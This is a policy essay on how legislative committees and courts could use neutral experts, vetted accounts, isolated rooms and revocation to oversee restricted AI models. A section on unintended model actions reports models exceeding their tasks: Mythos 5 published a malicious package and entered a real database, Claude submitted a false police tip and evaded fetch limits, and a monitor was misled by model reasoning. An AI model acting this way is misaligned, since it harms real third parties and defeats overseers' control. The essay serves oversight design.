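A master's findings do not bind the judge. If a party objects, the judge must decide the disputed questions of fact and law afresh. With the judge's approval, the parties can agree to a more lenient review of the factual findings, but not of the legal conclusions. The judge can set aside a master's procedural ruling only for an abuse of discretion. The U.S. Court of International Trade applies the same standards under its own version of the rule.

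A court can also appoint an expert witness under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Both sides learn the expert's findings, and either can question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine them in court. A master, by contrast, does part of the judge's job and normally does not testify. A judge would need an expert witness to find out whether an AI model could have carried out a particular break-in, but a master would be more useful for ruling on which of 300 proposed tests the defendant's own specialist may run.

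### Judge Dearie and the Mar-a-Lago documents

The best-known recent appointment of a special master lasted less than three months. In August 2022 the FBI searched Donald Trump's home at Mar-a-Lago, Florida, and took about 11,000 documents, roughly 100 of them marked classified. Trump sued and asked for a special master. On September 5, Judge Aileen Cannon agreed, and barred investigators from using the documents until the review was over. She chose Raymond Dearie, a senior judge from Brooklyn who had served on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to separate out personal items and anything that attorney-client or executive privilege might protect.

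Dearie moved quickly and asked awkward questions. He told Trump's lawyers to say whether they believed the FBI's inventory listed items that agents had not found at Mar-a-Lago. Cannon overruled him on that point and gave the review more time. By then, an appeals court had let the government resume using the documents marked classified and excused it from showing them to Dearie.

On December 1, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the 11th Circuit (2022) held that Cannon had lacked jurisdiction to stop the government from using lawfully seized records in a criminal investigation. ABA Journal reported that the ruling cancelled both Dearie's appointment and the ban on using the documents.

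Dearie's appointment shows that a master has only as much authority as the appointing judge, and that even a respected master can be overruled halfway through. That does not reflect badly on his work. The ban also kept most of the documents from investigators for 87 days. If a legislature created a neutral to examine restricted AI, it should define clearly in the statute what the neutral may decide, and a dispute over one test should not halt the rest of the inquiry.

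### Three engineers at Microsoft, then forty

Dearie had a fixed set of documents to review, but software changes while a neutral expert is studying it. Some courts have therefore set up technical committees that serve for years.

Microsoft agreed to a three-member committee in an antitrust settlement, which became the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002). The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. In a parallel case brought by states that had not settled, the judge refused to appoint a special master and told the states to form an enforcement committee with access to Microsoft's source code, according to eWeek's *Judge Goes Easy on Microsoft*.

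*Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the committee's work. Its contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, companies that would gain from strict oversight of Google, so its praise for the committee needs some discounting. But the details come largely from court filings. The committee had offices near Microsoft's, read source code, interviewed employees and installed monitoring software in data centers. It built tools to test Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before Microsoft released them. By 2006 the committee and its staff had grown to 40 people.

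They spent much of their effort on a requirement that Microsoft document how its software communicated, so that rivals' servers could work with Windows. Microsoft expected this to take nine months, but it took years, partly because engineers who understood the older code had left. The committee logged thousands of errors in the documentation and set deadlines of seven days for urgent ones and 17 days for medium-priority ones. Sometimes it wrote the missing documentation itself, and Microsoft adopted some of that text unchanged. This got results, but it also meant the committee was partly checking its own work.

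### The committee watching Google

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta decided on remedies for Google's illegal monopoly in online search, including a requirement that Google share data with competitors. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) created a committee of five experts to help enforce the remedies. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and a majority of those three choose the other two. Nobody who worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months may serve without the court's approval.

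On reasonable notice, committee members can interview Google's staff, copy documents and get access to any system that employees can use. They may "study, interrogate, and interact with" the company's source code and algorithms. Google pays for the committee and its staff. If Google thinks a bill is unreasonable, it has to prove that to the judge and put the disputed sum in escrow meanwhile.

The committee's members and staff sign confidentiality agreements, and members may not make public statements about its activities. The committee reports in writing to the plaintiffs, every three months at first, and must tell them at once if it suspects Google of evading the judgment. Courthouse News reported that Mehta described the committee as an "instrument" to assist the Justice Department. The committee is therefore independent of Google but less clearly neutral between Google and the government.

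Although Google had a role in the appointments, the parties still argued at length over terms. PYMNTS reported that the plaintiffs wanted full-time members on salaries like those of senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-timers paid like expert witnesses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) gives the early chronology. The court appointed the first three members on January 21, 2026, but they could not begin until they had signed their agreements on March 30, 115 days after the judgment. On May 4, the separate agreement they needed to see source code was still a draft, and Google had not answered a request from early April for advice on how the committee should protect Google's information.

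Mehta later approved the last two members, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and the technology executive CJ Saretto, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. In August the parties were still working out the terms for staff. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) from that month proposes that no court could make staff testify about their work for the committee. It also lists companies that members and staff could not work for until a year after leaving, unless the court made an exception. The list covers most of the best-paid job market for AI engineers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek, because Mehta counted makers of generative AI among Google's competitors in his judgment.

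Both sides have appealed, so the committee could lose its purpose, as Dearie did. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the plaintiffs wanted the appeals court to toughen the remedies. The plaintiffs had told Mehta that competitors would start receiving data in late fall 2026 at the earliest, nearly a year into a six-year judgment. That schedule is slow but not a failure, since Mehta had allowed a year for setup.

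Google and the plaintiffs also disagreed about how much Google could see of the confidential information that rivals gave the committee. Google may contest the committee's recommendations in court, which is hard to do without knowing their basis. But rivals may disclose less if they expect Google to read it. Chris May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that Mehta thought Google deserved more information about the committee. A developer would probably make the same demand about an overseer's tests of its model, and the demand would have some merit once the overseer had published an accusation.

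A technical committee's judgment can be wrong, or at least open to dispute. In a separate case over Google's app store, another technical committee accepted Google's plan to list rival stores on a different page from its search results. MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026) reports that Epic Games asked the judge to reject that conclusion as inconsistent with the trial record. Epic could make this argument because it had taken part in the trial. A congressional committee that had never seen a model at work would find it much harder to spot its expert's mistakes.

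### Canada's panels of arbiters

Legislatures have used neutrals mostly to end standoffs. In December 2009, Canada's House of Commons ordered the government to hand over uncensored files on prisoners whom Canadian troops had transferred to Afghan custody, where some allegedly faced torture. The government refused. In April 2010, the Speaker ruled that the House was entitled to the files, but gave the parties time to find a way to protect the secrets in them.

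Under the agreement they signed that June, a few members of Parliament swore an oath of secrecy, read the originals and chose what was relevant. Three retired judges then decided how to release that material, for example by blacking out a name or writing a summary. The judges also ruled on whether the members could see legal advice and cabinet papers. Their decisions were final. The New Democrats refused to take part. In June 2011, after the governing Conservatives had won a majority, the government published about 4,000 of roughly 40,000 pages and ended the process despite objections that the work was unfinished.

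Parliament used the same design for files about two scientists who lost their jobs at the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg. The House ordered the government to produce the files in June 2021, but it took the Speaker to court instead. After an election, four parties agreed in 2022 on a committee of members and a new panel of three former judges. About 600 pages came out in February 2024, 32 months after the order. The members who had read the originals said the earlier censorship seemed mostly to have protected the public health agency from embarrassment.

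That last finding is a good argument for the Canadian design. The members could judge the government's secrecy claims because they had read the files, and the arbiters decided only what everyone else could see. But neither process was fast, even with a panel of retired judges, and the panel could not keep the first one going once the government no longer needed opposition votes.

### Kurt Graulich and the NSA's search terms

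Germany gave its neutral expert a much larger role. From 2014, a Bundestag committee investigated surveillance by the American NSA and the help it got from Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. The NSA had given the BND search terms, such as phone numbers and email addresses, to look for in the communications it intercepted. The BND had rejected about 40,000 of these terms, and the committee wanted the list because it would show whom the NSA had tried to spy on through the BND.

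The government would not provide the list without American consent. In 2015 it appointed Kurt Graulich, a retired federal administrative judge, to study the list and report on it. The governing parties' majority on the committee accepted this, but the opposition did not. Graulich found that the NSA had broken its agreement with Germany and that many of the terms targeted European governments and institutions. He gave the government and the committee a secret version of his report, and a long public version also appeared.

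Graulich's report gave the public a good deal of information it would not otherwise have had. But the committee could not check how he had classified the terms, and opposition members complained that he had relied on the BND for his workspace and technical explanations. German law lets an inquiry committee appoint an investigator who answers to the committee, but the government chose Graulich itself, after refusing to let the committee see the terms.

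The opposition parties went to the Federal Constitutional Court and lost. In October 2016 the court held that Graulich's report had not satisfied the committee's right to evidence, but that the government could still withhold the list. Releasing it against American wishes could have damaged intelligence cooperation, and the court thought the committee could do most of its work without the individual terms. An overseer that accepts a neutral's report in place of the material may therefore never see the material itself, even if a court agrees that the report does not satisfy the overseer's right to evidence.

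### Three different jobs

| The neutral's job | Example | What the overseer or party receives |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding disputes over access | Canada's arbiters | The material itself, with rulings on what to withhold or publish |
| Filtering | Dearie at Mar-a-Lago | Whatever remains after the neutral removes protected items |
| Examining | Graulich, the technical committees | A report |

The overseer gives up more with each of these jobs. If the neutral rules on disputes, the overseer's members can still read the evidence and argue about it. If the neutral filters the evidence, members don't see part of it, but they can draw their own conclusions from the rest. If the neutral examines the evidence for them, the overseer depends on that person's skill and honesty for the conclusions too.

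Having a neutral expert examine the material can still be the best choice when the overseer could not use it anyway. Few legislators could have learned much from millions of lines of Windows source code, but most could have read 40,000 search terms with a little help. Restricted AI is somewhere in between, because anyone can type a question into a model, but designing a fair test of its hacking ability takes a specialist.

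### A neutral who runs the model

A court or committee could have a neutral operate a restricted model on its behalf, so nobody on its own staff would have an account. The overseer would write down what it wanted to know and agree on how to score the answers. The neutral would get less-restricted access from the developer, run the tests, keep a full record and report the results.

A neutral expert could help answer the question that four House members put to the Commerce Department in June 2026, whether Anthropic's system could do anything that other AI tools could not. The expert could give 200 hacking tasks to Fable, using the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported, and the same tasks to three competing models. If the expert reported that Fable completed 70 and the best competitor 64, the committee would have good evidence that the danger was not unique to Anthropic, without receiving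 any working attacks.

This arrangement would prevent a spy from using an aide's stolen password to reach the model, and an aide from running a private query for a friend. Dangerous output would stay with people who know how to store it. A developer or agency would also find it harder to refuse one supervised team than dozens of congressional offices. The neutral's team would still be a target, though, and it might not stay small, since the Microsoft committee and its staff grew from three people to 40.

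The most serious drawback of having a neutral run the tests is that it hampers follow-up questions. Testers usually base each prompt on the model's earlier answers, for example by following up on a strange one. If an inquiry needs 15 rounds and the neutral takes two working days over each, it will last six weeks, while an investigator with direct access might finish in an afternoon. A neutral working from a list of prompts may also ignore an odd answer that an investigator who knew the case would have pursued. British special advocates have a similar problem because they generally cannot question their clients after seeing the secret evidence.

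Sitting the investigator next to the operator would recover much of this. She could suggest each new prompt and see a description of the answer, while the operator held back any dangerous detail. This would resemble Anthropic's demonstration to the House Homeland Security Committee in May 2026, except that the committee would choose the tasks and the company would not run the model.

A neutral appointed after a dispute begins will often arrive too late. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Mythos and Fable lasted 18 days, and Google's committee needed 115 days just to sign its first agreements. The overseer would have to choose the operator, settle the contract and arrange the computers before any dispute, perhaps for a fixed term of several years.

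Independence depends on who chooses the operator and who receives the results. For Congress, the majority and minority could each choose one member of a small team, and those two could choose a third, much as the parties did in the Microsoft case. The developer could pay under Google's terms, which make nonpayment a violation in itself. Rules on later employment would need care, because a one-year ban on working for any leading AI company would discourage people who know how to test the models from joining the team.

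Google's confidentiality rules would suit a legislature badly, because a legislative committee needs to publish its findings and question the person who made them. A court-appointed expert witness is a better model for that committee than the master or the technical committee. The operator should have to testify, in closed session where necessary, about how many attempts each test took and what the team left out. The legislative committee could also have a second specialist repeat a sample of the tests from the sealed record, a check that the Bundestag committee never had on Graulich's work.

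## Which controls still work when the secret is a capability instead of a document?

Unlike a secret document, which does harm once disclosed, a capability does harm when someone uses it. If an aide shows a foreign agent a list of informers, the informers are in danger immediately, and nobody can make the agent forget the names. If the agent instead steals the aide's password to a restricted AI model, he harms nobody until he uses the model, and he can do no more with it once somebody closes the account.

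Legislatures and courts designed most of their controls to prevent disclosure. Some of these work better on a capability, because a user can't memorize a model and carry it out of the room, as a negotiator could with the terms of Nokia's license with Apple. Others work worse, because a user can use the model to break into a bank's computers without telling anyone a secret.

The distinction between capabilities and documents is not perfect. If a restricted model writes an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), that program is a document that someone can copy and sell. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are also a file, and a thief who copied them would have a capability that nobody could switch off. But overseers would rarely need the weights, since they could use the model through the developer's servers. The main risks of their access would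 be stolen accounts, dangerous output and mistakes by the model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of vetted users

Both companies already give selected outsiders less-restricted access for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. After approval, an administrator must still enable the access for particular users or projects, and in most cases the user must also turn it on for each request. Even then, some requests are refused.

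Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that all three include Mythos 5.1 and that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), gives more of the rules. At higher tiers, the model blocks less and the checks on identity and security are stricter. This table covers the two lower tiers and leaves out the third, Specialized Access.

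| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises | Authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Security monitoring, responding to break-ins, analyzing malware |
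| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations only | Testing defenses by simulating attacks |

Both developers can watch what these users do. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of joining, and LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the program as giving specialists models without their filters in return for closer surveillance. OpenAI does not exempt Daybreak users from data retention by default. Retention helps a developer investigate misuse, but a committee that joined on these terms would let the developer see its questions, creating the same danger as the Justice Department's search logs.

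A forensic expert working for a committee would do much the same work as a Blue or Defense Access user, but the standard terms fit less well, so an overseer would have to negotiate different ones. OpenAI allows work only on systems or data that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorization to examine. A committee investigating a break-in at an agency might therefore need the agency's permission or a legal order that OpenAI would accept instead. Access is also for internal use only, which would prevent a neutral operator from running tests for a committee. Neither company lists checking its own claims among the purposes of its scheme.

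Both schemes are for cybersecurity, so an investigator of a laboratory accident would need a separate arrangement for biology. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 handled biology requests as it did hacking requests, by openly sending the user to a less powerful model. Under another restriction, the model still answered, but Anthropic limited how effective the answer was without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Someone probing the model's limits is much more likely to trigger this restriction than an ordinary customer, and would then report that the model was weaker than it is. An access agreement should require the developer to disclose any such limit and remove it for testing.

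### Vetting and the April breach

A background investigation can reveal an aide's debts or foreign contacts, but it cannot predict whether someone will steal the aide's password. It also misses anyone nobody thought to investigate.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to it the same day. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that they managed this partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. The Next Web also wrote that a current employee of an Anthropic contractor had apparently helped. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

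The group came in through a supplier, so it did not need to get past the vetting of Apple, Google or any other launch partner. Congress and the courts also depend on suppliers. An overseer that carefully vetted five investigators but let an unvetted contractor administer their accounts would have the same weakness.

Developers have since strengthened sign-in security. OpenAI requires anyone with individual Daybreak access to use a physical security key, which holds a credential that nobody can copy to another device. Users who drop this protection can lose access. Anthropic's Defense Access users have until December 15, 2026, to adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing and to stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to identify themselves. These measures should defeat a thief who tricks an aide into typing a password on a fake page. They would do little to stop someone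 who signs in with real credentials and lets friends use the session, though vetting can at least reduce that risk.

### How the risk grows with the number of accounts

Suppose each account has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The 1 percent is an illustration, since no one has published a measured rate for accounts like these. The chance that ten accounts all stay safe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, which leaves a 9.6 percent chance that at least one is compromised. For *n* accounts, each with a yearly risk *p*, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the same 1 percent risk, the chance for 50 accounts is 39.5 percent.

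Now suppose the accounts work only from computers in one guarded room. A password stolen elsewhere is useless, so the risk to each account might fall to 0.1 percent. But an attacker could compromise the room's own computers. If the yearly chance of that is 1 percent, the total risk for 50 accounts is 5.8 percent. OpenAI already applies part of this idea to its most restricted hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, which accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

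| Arrangement | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 accounts, usable anywhere | 9.6% |
| 50 accounts, usable anywhere | 39.5% |
| 50 accounts, usable anywhere, each open for only three months | 11.8% |
| 10 accounts, one room | 2.0% |
| 50 accounts, one room | 5.8% |

Narrowing permissions reduces the damage from a stolen account more than it reduces the chance of a theft. If only five of the 50 accounts can use the model's full hacking ability, the chance that at least one account is stolen is still 39.5 percent, but the chance that at least one of those five is stolen is only 4.9 percent. A thief who stole one of the other 45 would get something closer to the public version.

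Real accounts are not independent, because aides in one office share an email system, a help desk and perhaps a careless contractor. In the extreme case, the whole risk comes from one shared contractor with a 1 percent chance of a breach each year. The chance of any compromise is then only 1 percent a year, but a breach exposes all 50 accounts. The expected number of compromised accounts is half an account a year, the same as if each account had its own independent 1 percent risk.

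One stolen account may give a thief nearly everything a restricted model can do, because every overseer's account reaches the same system. Stealing 49 more might add little, whereas 50 compromised readers of documents would usually be much worse than one, because each may have seen different files. Controls should therefore aim to reduce the chance of even one compromise. A query limit, which frustrated the Times in its dispute with OpenAI, would help because it would also apply to a thief using a stolen account.

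### Permission for a task

Need-to-know rules grant access document by document, but a model isn't divided into separate files, and a user can use the same account to analyze existing malware and to write new malware. An equivalent rule has to limit what the user may do with the model, for instance by subject, tool or target.

Limits on subject matter are the most obvious control and probably the least reliable. Developers enforce them with classifiers, programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden. But defenders and attackers often make the same requests, and users can easily lie about their purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards still block some legitimate programming work.

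A system can check other things with more confidence, such as which model a user has opened, which files it can read, which machines it can contact and how many queries it has answered. An investigator examining malware from a breached agency could have an account that can read the seized files and run them on a sealed test network, but cannot connect to any machine outside it. If she were dishonest, she could still learn a good deal about malware, but could not use the account to attack anyone directly.

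OpenAI's per-request switch could help reveal unusual use. If users have to turn on the less-restricted setting for each request, whoever keeps the log can count how often they do it without reading their questions. An examiner who usually needed it for 40 requests a week and suddenly made 4,000 would stand out.

The drawback, as with need to know, is that whoever defines the task has power over the inquiry. An examiner who starts with the malware may discover that the real problem was a patch the agency never installed, and then want to test the patch. If each change of direction needs the developer's approval, the developer can follow the investigation and delay it. An overseer would do better to agree on a broad task at the start, such as reconstructing a particular intrusion, and seek approval again only for a clearly more dangerous kind of work.

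### When the model does something nobody asked for

Vetting and permissions apply to the person using the model, but the model can still cause harm by acting wrongly on its own, even when that person is honest and authorized. The most relevant case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and AISI deliberately gave it internet access, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

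AISI has specialist testers, which a congressional committee lacks. A committee that repeated the exercise with the same settings could have expected similar trouble.

Four other incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environments gave it to them. Anthropic found that in one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

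Anthropic at first attributed these incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When its researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems might be real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic was cautious about what those rates predict, because the later models always said they thought the test was a simulation, which it was.

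These are extreme conditions, in which a tester has told the model to attack something. Less serious errors also occur in ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. The company said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

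On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The incident involved neither a restricted model nor a malicious user.

Some of the October cases involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House about them and notified the agencies. If a committee's model caused a similar incident involving the agency under investigation, the agency could reasonably complain of an intrusion, and the committee might spend the next month of its inquiry on that complaint.

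The best protection is to keep the model away from real systems. Anthropic believes that the four incidents in its partner's tests would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI also no longer enables internet access by default.

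Courts already require source code to be reviewed on computers with no network connection. A model on the developer's servers can only be reached through a connection to them, so the room should allow that connection and block all others. Someone should also test the block before each session, because the environment in the partner's tests was supposed to be isolated but wasn't.

Isolation matters most for a user with less-restricted access, because such a user asks the developer to remove classifiers like the cyber classifiers on Fable 5, Anthropic's public model. Anthropic found that those classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

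Supervision has to change too. A guard can watch a member of parliament read for two hours, but the runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so supervising them would require software that can stop a run overnight. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this kind of behavior. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterward did less well. One missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation.

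### What may leave the room

A rule against copying is easy to enforce when visitors leave with a page of handwritten notes. But a session with a model may produce thousands of lines of code or a long technical analysis, and the investigator came to get that output. The rule therefore has to be replaced with a review of what she takes away.

A proper review of this kind is slow. A specialist who checks 200 lines of code an hour would need 50 hours for a 10,000-line program, and could still miss a dangerous function. If the reviewer works for the developer under investigation, the developer will learn the findings before the committee decides what to do with them.

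Overseers could avoid much of this work by deciding in advance what kind of output they need. To test a claim about hacking ability, a committee needs to know how many tasks a model completed, how many attempts it took and how hard the tasks were. A reviewer can clear those figures in minutes. The exploits can stay in the room, or go only to the company that has to repair the software.

Long analyses are difficult to release safely. A forensic report on a break-in is convincing because it explains in detail how the attack worked, but those details may help the next attacker. A committee could publish the conclusions and keep the technical annex in a secure room, where a second specialist could check it. The public would then have to trust two specialists, which is better than having to trust one.

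A second AI model could review the output first and flag suspicious passages. It would be safer to show that model the output without the first model's explanation, since Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor. A person should still make the decision about code.

Promises of secrecy do much less to control a capability. An aide who uses a restricted model to break into a rival candidate's email has disclosed nothing, and so may not have broken a nondisclosure agreement. Protective orders have a more useful clause, which lets readers use material only for the lawsuit in which they received it. OpenAI's terms similarly forbid users to compromise a computer system without authorization. These limits on use make punishment easier and warn careless people, but they will not stop someone who already plans to commit a crime.

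A nondisclosure agreement is still worth having for test results. If a test uncovers an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, that flaw is an ordinary secret, and anyone who learns of it can leak it.

### Cutting off access

Revocation improves most when the secret is a capability. Deleting the leaked files could not make Samsung's staff forget Apple's license terms, but a user loses access to a model once the developer closes the account. The developer can do that within minutes, without locating the user.

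Anthropic revoked access to Mythos for a South Korean telecommunications company whose use of the model had alarmed officials. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said the company had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that a threat of export controls had not prompted the revocation.

But an exploit stolen before an account is closed will still work until the software's maker repairs the flaw and users install the update. Revocation also depends on someone noticing the problem, which can take months. One of the four incidents in the partner's tests happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity for other incidents, and its first scan flagged 9.2 million of those records for a closer look.

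Easy revocation is also dangerous to an overseer. After OpenAI found an error in its own verification process, it removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologized, but those users had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision, and a contract or purchase does not by itself guarantee access. These rules are sensible for a company worried about impostors, but a committee could lose its main tool three weeks before a hearing because of someone else's mistake, or because of a decision that the developer described as a mistake.

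Suspending a person and ending the inquiry's access should be separate decisions. A developer that suspects an account has been stolen should be able to freeze it immediately, without anyone's approval. The committee's other approved users should keep working and still be able to see the frozen user's records. An outside decision-maker could then settle within days whether the suspension was justified. One investigator would be unable to work in the meantime, which seems acceptable if it lets the developer stop a thief quickly.

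### Clearances that arrive after the restriction has lost its point

A classified document about an informer may need protection for decades, but restricting a model protects the public only while attackers can't get something equally good elsewhere. The most likely alternative is an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can revoke access afterward.

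Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models on sale to the public. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Several other major releases since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind when they appeared. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

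A Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor took an average of 243 days in 2026, longer than any of those gaps. Suppose a House member requested one for an aide on the day a powerful new model went on public sale. Even if an open-weight model took 175 days to match it, anyone could have been using the open-weight model for more than two months before the aide got an answer.

This comparison makes the mismatch look somewhat worse than it is for restricted models. Raschka starts from a model the public can buy, and he notes that companies may reach the same scores earlier in private. If a restricted model is six months ahead of the public ones, and open-weight models are three months behind those, about 276 days pass before anyone can download a model that matches it. The aide would get the clearance about a month before that. Open-weight models may also lag further in hacking ability than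 a general score shows.

Open-weight models are nevertheless already dangerous enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which one of them, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

An overseer can avoid most of the delay by vetting people before it needs a particular model and letting their approval carry over to the next one. Anthropic's program includes new models as they appear. OpenAI is stricter, since approval for Daybreak Red does not include GPT-6 Cyber. For a commercial model, an overseer may not need a full clearance. The checks could also become lighter as a model ages, because a thief has little reason to steal an account once an equally capable model is available to download.

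An overseer may still need access to a restricted model after the danger has passed. For some work, such as analyzing malware, a committee could switch to an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer or agency could read its questions or cut off its access. But to judge whether the Commerce Department was right to restrict Fable in June 2026, a committee would have to test the version of Fable available that month, with the same safeguards. Companies retire old versions. OpenAI, for example, plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027. A committee that began asking about that model in spring 2027 would need OpenAI to have kept a working copy.

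## What could access look like for a legislative committee and for a court?

A committee or judge who wanted to use a restricted model would first face their own institution's rules on AI, which are mostly about chatbots for office work.

### What the House, Senate and federal courts allow now

Staff in both chambers of Congress may use ordinary chatbots for official work, but the approved chatbots differ. AEI notes that Claude is approved in the House but not in the Senate. Federal courts set their own local rules. In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts gave them interim guidance that allows judges and staff to experiment with AI.

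| Institution | Chatbots allowed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| House | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | No constituents' details or other sensitive material; a person must finalize legislation |
| Senate | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini | No tool that can reach Senate drives or email by itself |
| Federal courts | Each court decides | Users should check the results and should not delegate the deciding of cases |

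The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces in full a March 2026 memo that promised every Senate employee a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The cost is hard to find; POPVOX scanned Senate spending records up to March 2026 and could not identify any payments to OpenAI or Anthropic.

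Testing a model's hacking ability usually requires an AI agent. According to Keeping Pace, a newsletter from the POPVOX Foundation, no parliament has formally approved agents for internal use. A committee would therefore need an exception from its own chamber before asking a developer for access. The rules for staff who handle secrets are also unclear. When The New York Times asked how the Senate Intelligence Committee uses chatbots, a spokesperson for its Democrats declined to comment, citing security.

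### Illustration: a committee tests an agency's claim

This case and its numbers are invented. In March 2027, the Commerce Department cuts most users off from a model called Kestrel. The department tells a House committee that Kestrel can take over a company's computer network without human help, and that no model sold to the public can do so. The committee wants to know whether both statements are true.

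The committee votes to authorize a test. Its chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) send the two questions in writing to Commerce and the developer. Within a week, Commerce must identify the tests behind its claim, and the developer must list, under oath, every similar test it has run. The publishers spent months negotiating with OpenAI over tools that only the company knew about, and the list is meant to spare the committee the same delay.

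The chair and the ranking member each choose two investigators from a list of specialists whom a House security office vetted at the start of the Congress. Commerce and the developer may report a concern about someone to that office, but they cannot veto anyone.

House committees customarily give the minority about a third of their staff and money. An equal share is better here because the minority will dismiss a test it could not influence, and because majorities change. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expected many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats retook Congress in January 2027. On that forecast, a Republican chair who gave the minority a third in 2026 would have left their own party with the same share within months.

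The investigators work in the committee's secure room, on House-owned computers. The only outside connection goes to the developer's servers, and a technician tests the block on all other traffic before each session. A neutral operator runs the models while the investigators sit alongside and choose what to try next. The investigators may attack only the 40 simulated networks that the committee's contractor built. They may not use Kestrel to target a real computer, research a named person or write anything for publication.

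The investigators run Kestrel, the best publicly sold model and the best open-weight model 25 times each on every network, for a total of 3,000 runs. Each side also gets 300 runs to use as it likes. At an assumed $50 a run, all 3,600 would cost $180,000, less than a quarter of what The New York Times wanted from OpenAI. The agreement should set the number of runs rather than a dollar amount, because the developer sets the price.

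Twenty-five attempts are enough to find most abilities but not all. A model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all 25 attempts about 7 percent of the time. More attempts take longer. If each run lasts ten hours and 200 run at once, the shared tests take a little over six days. Software stops any run that tries to leave its simulated network.

The House Sergeant at Arms keeps the log in encrypted form. All four investigators can read the shared runs, but each side's extra runs stay private until the testing ends, when both sides must disclose them in full. The contract bars the developer's employees from reading the prompts unless an automated monitor detects an attack on a real system. Employees could still break this rule, because the prompts have to pass through the developer's servers, so the contract should include a penalty for doing so.

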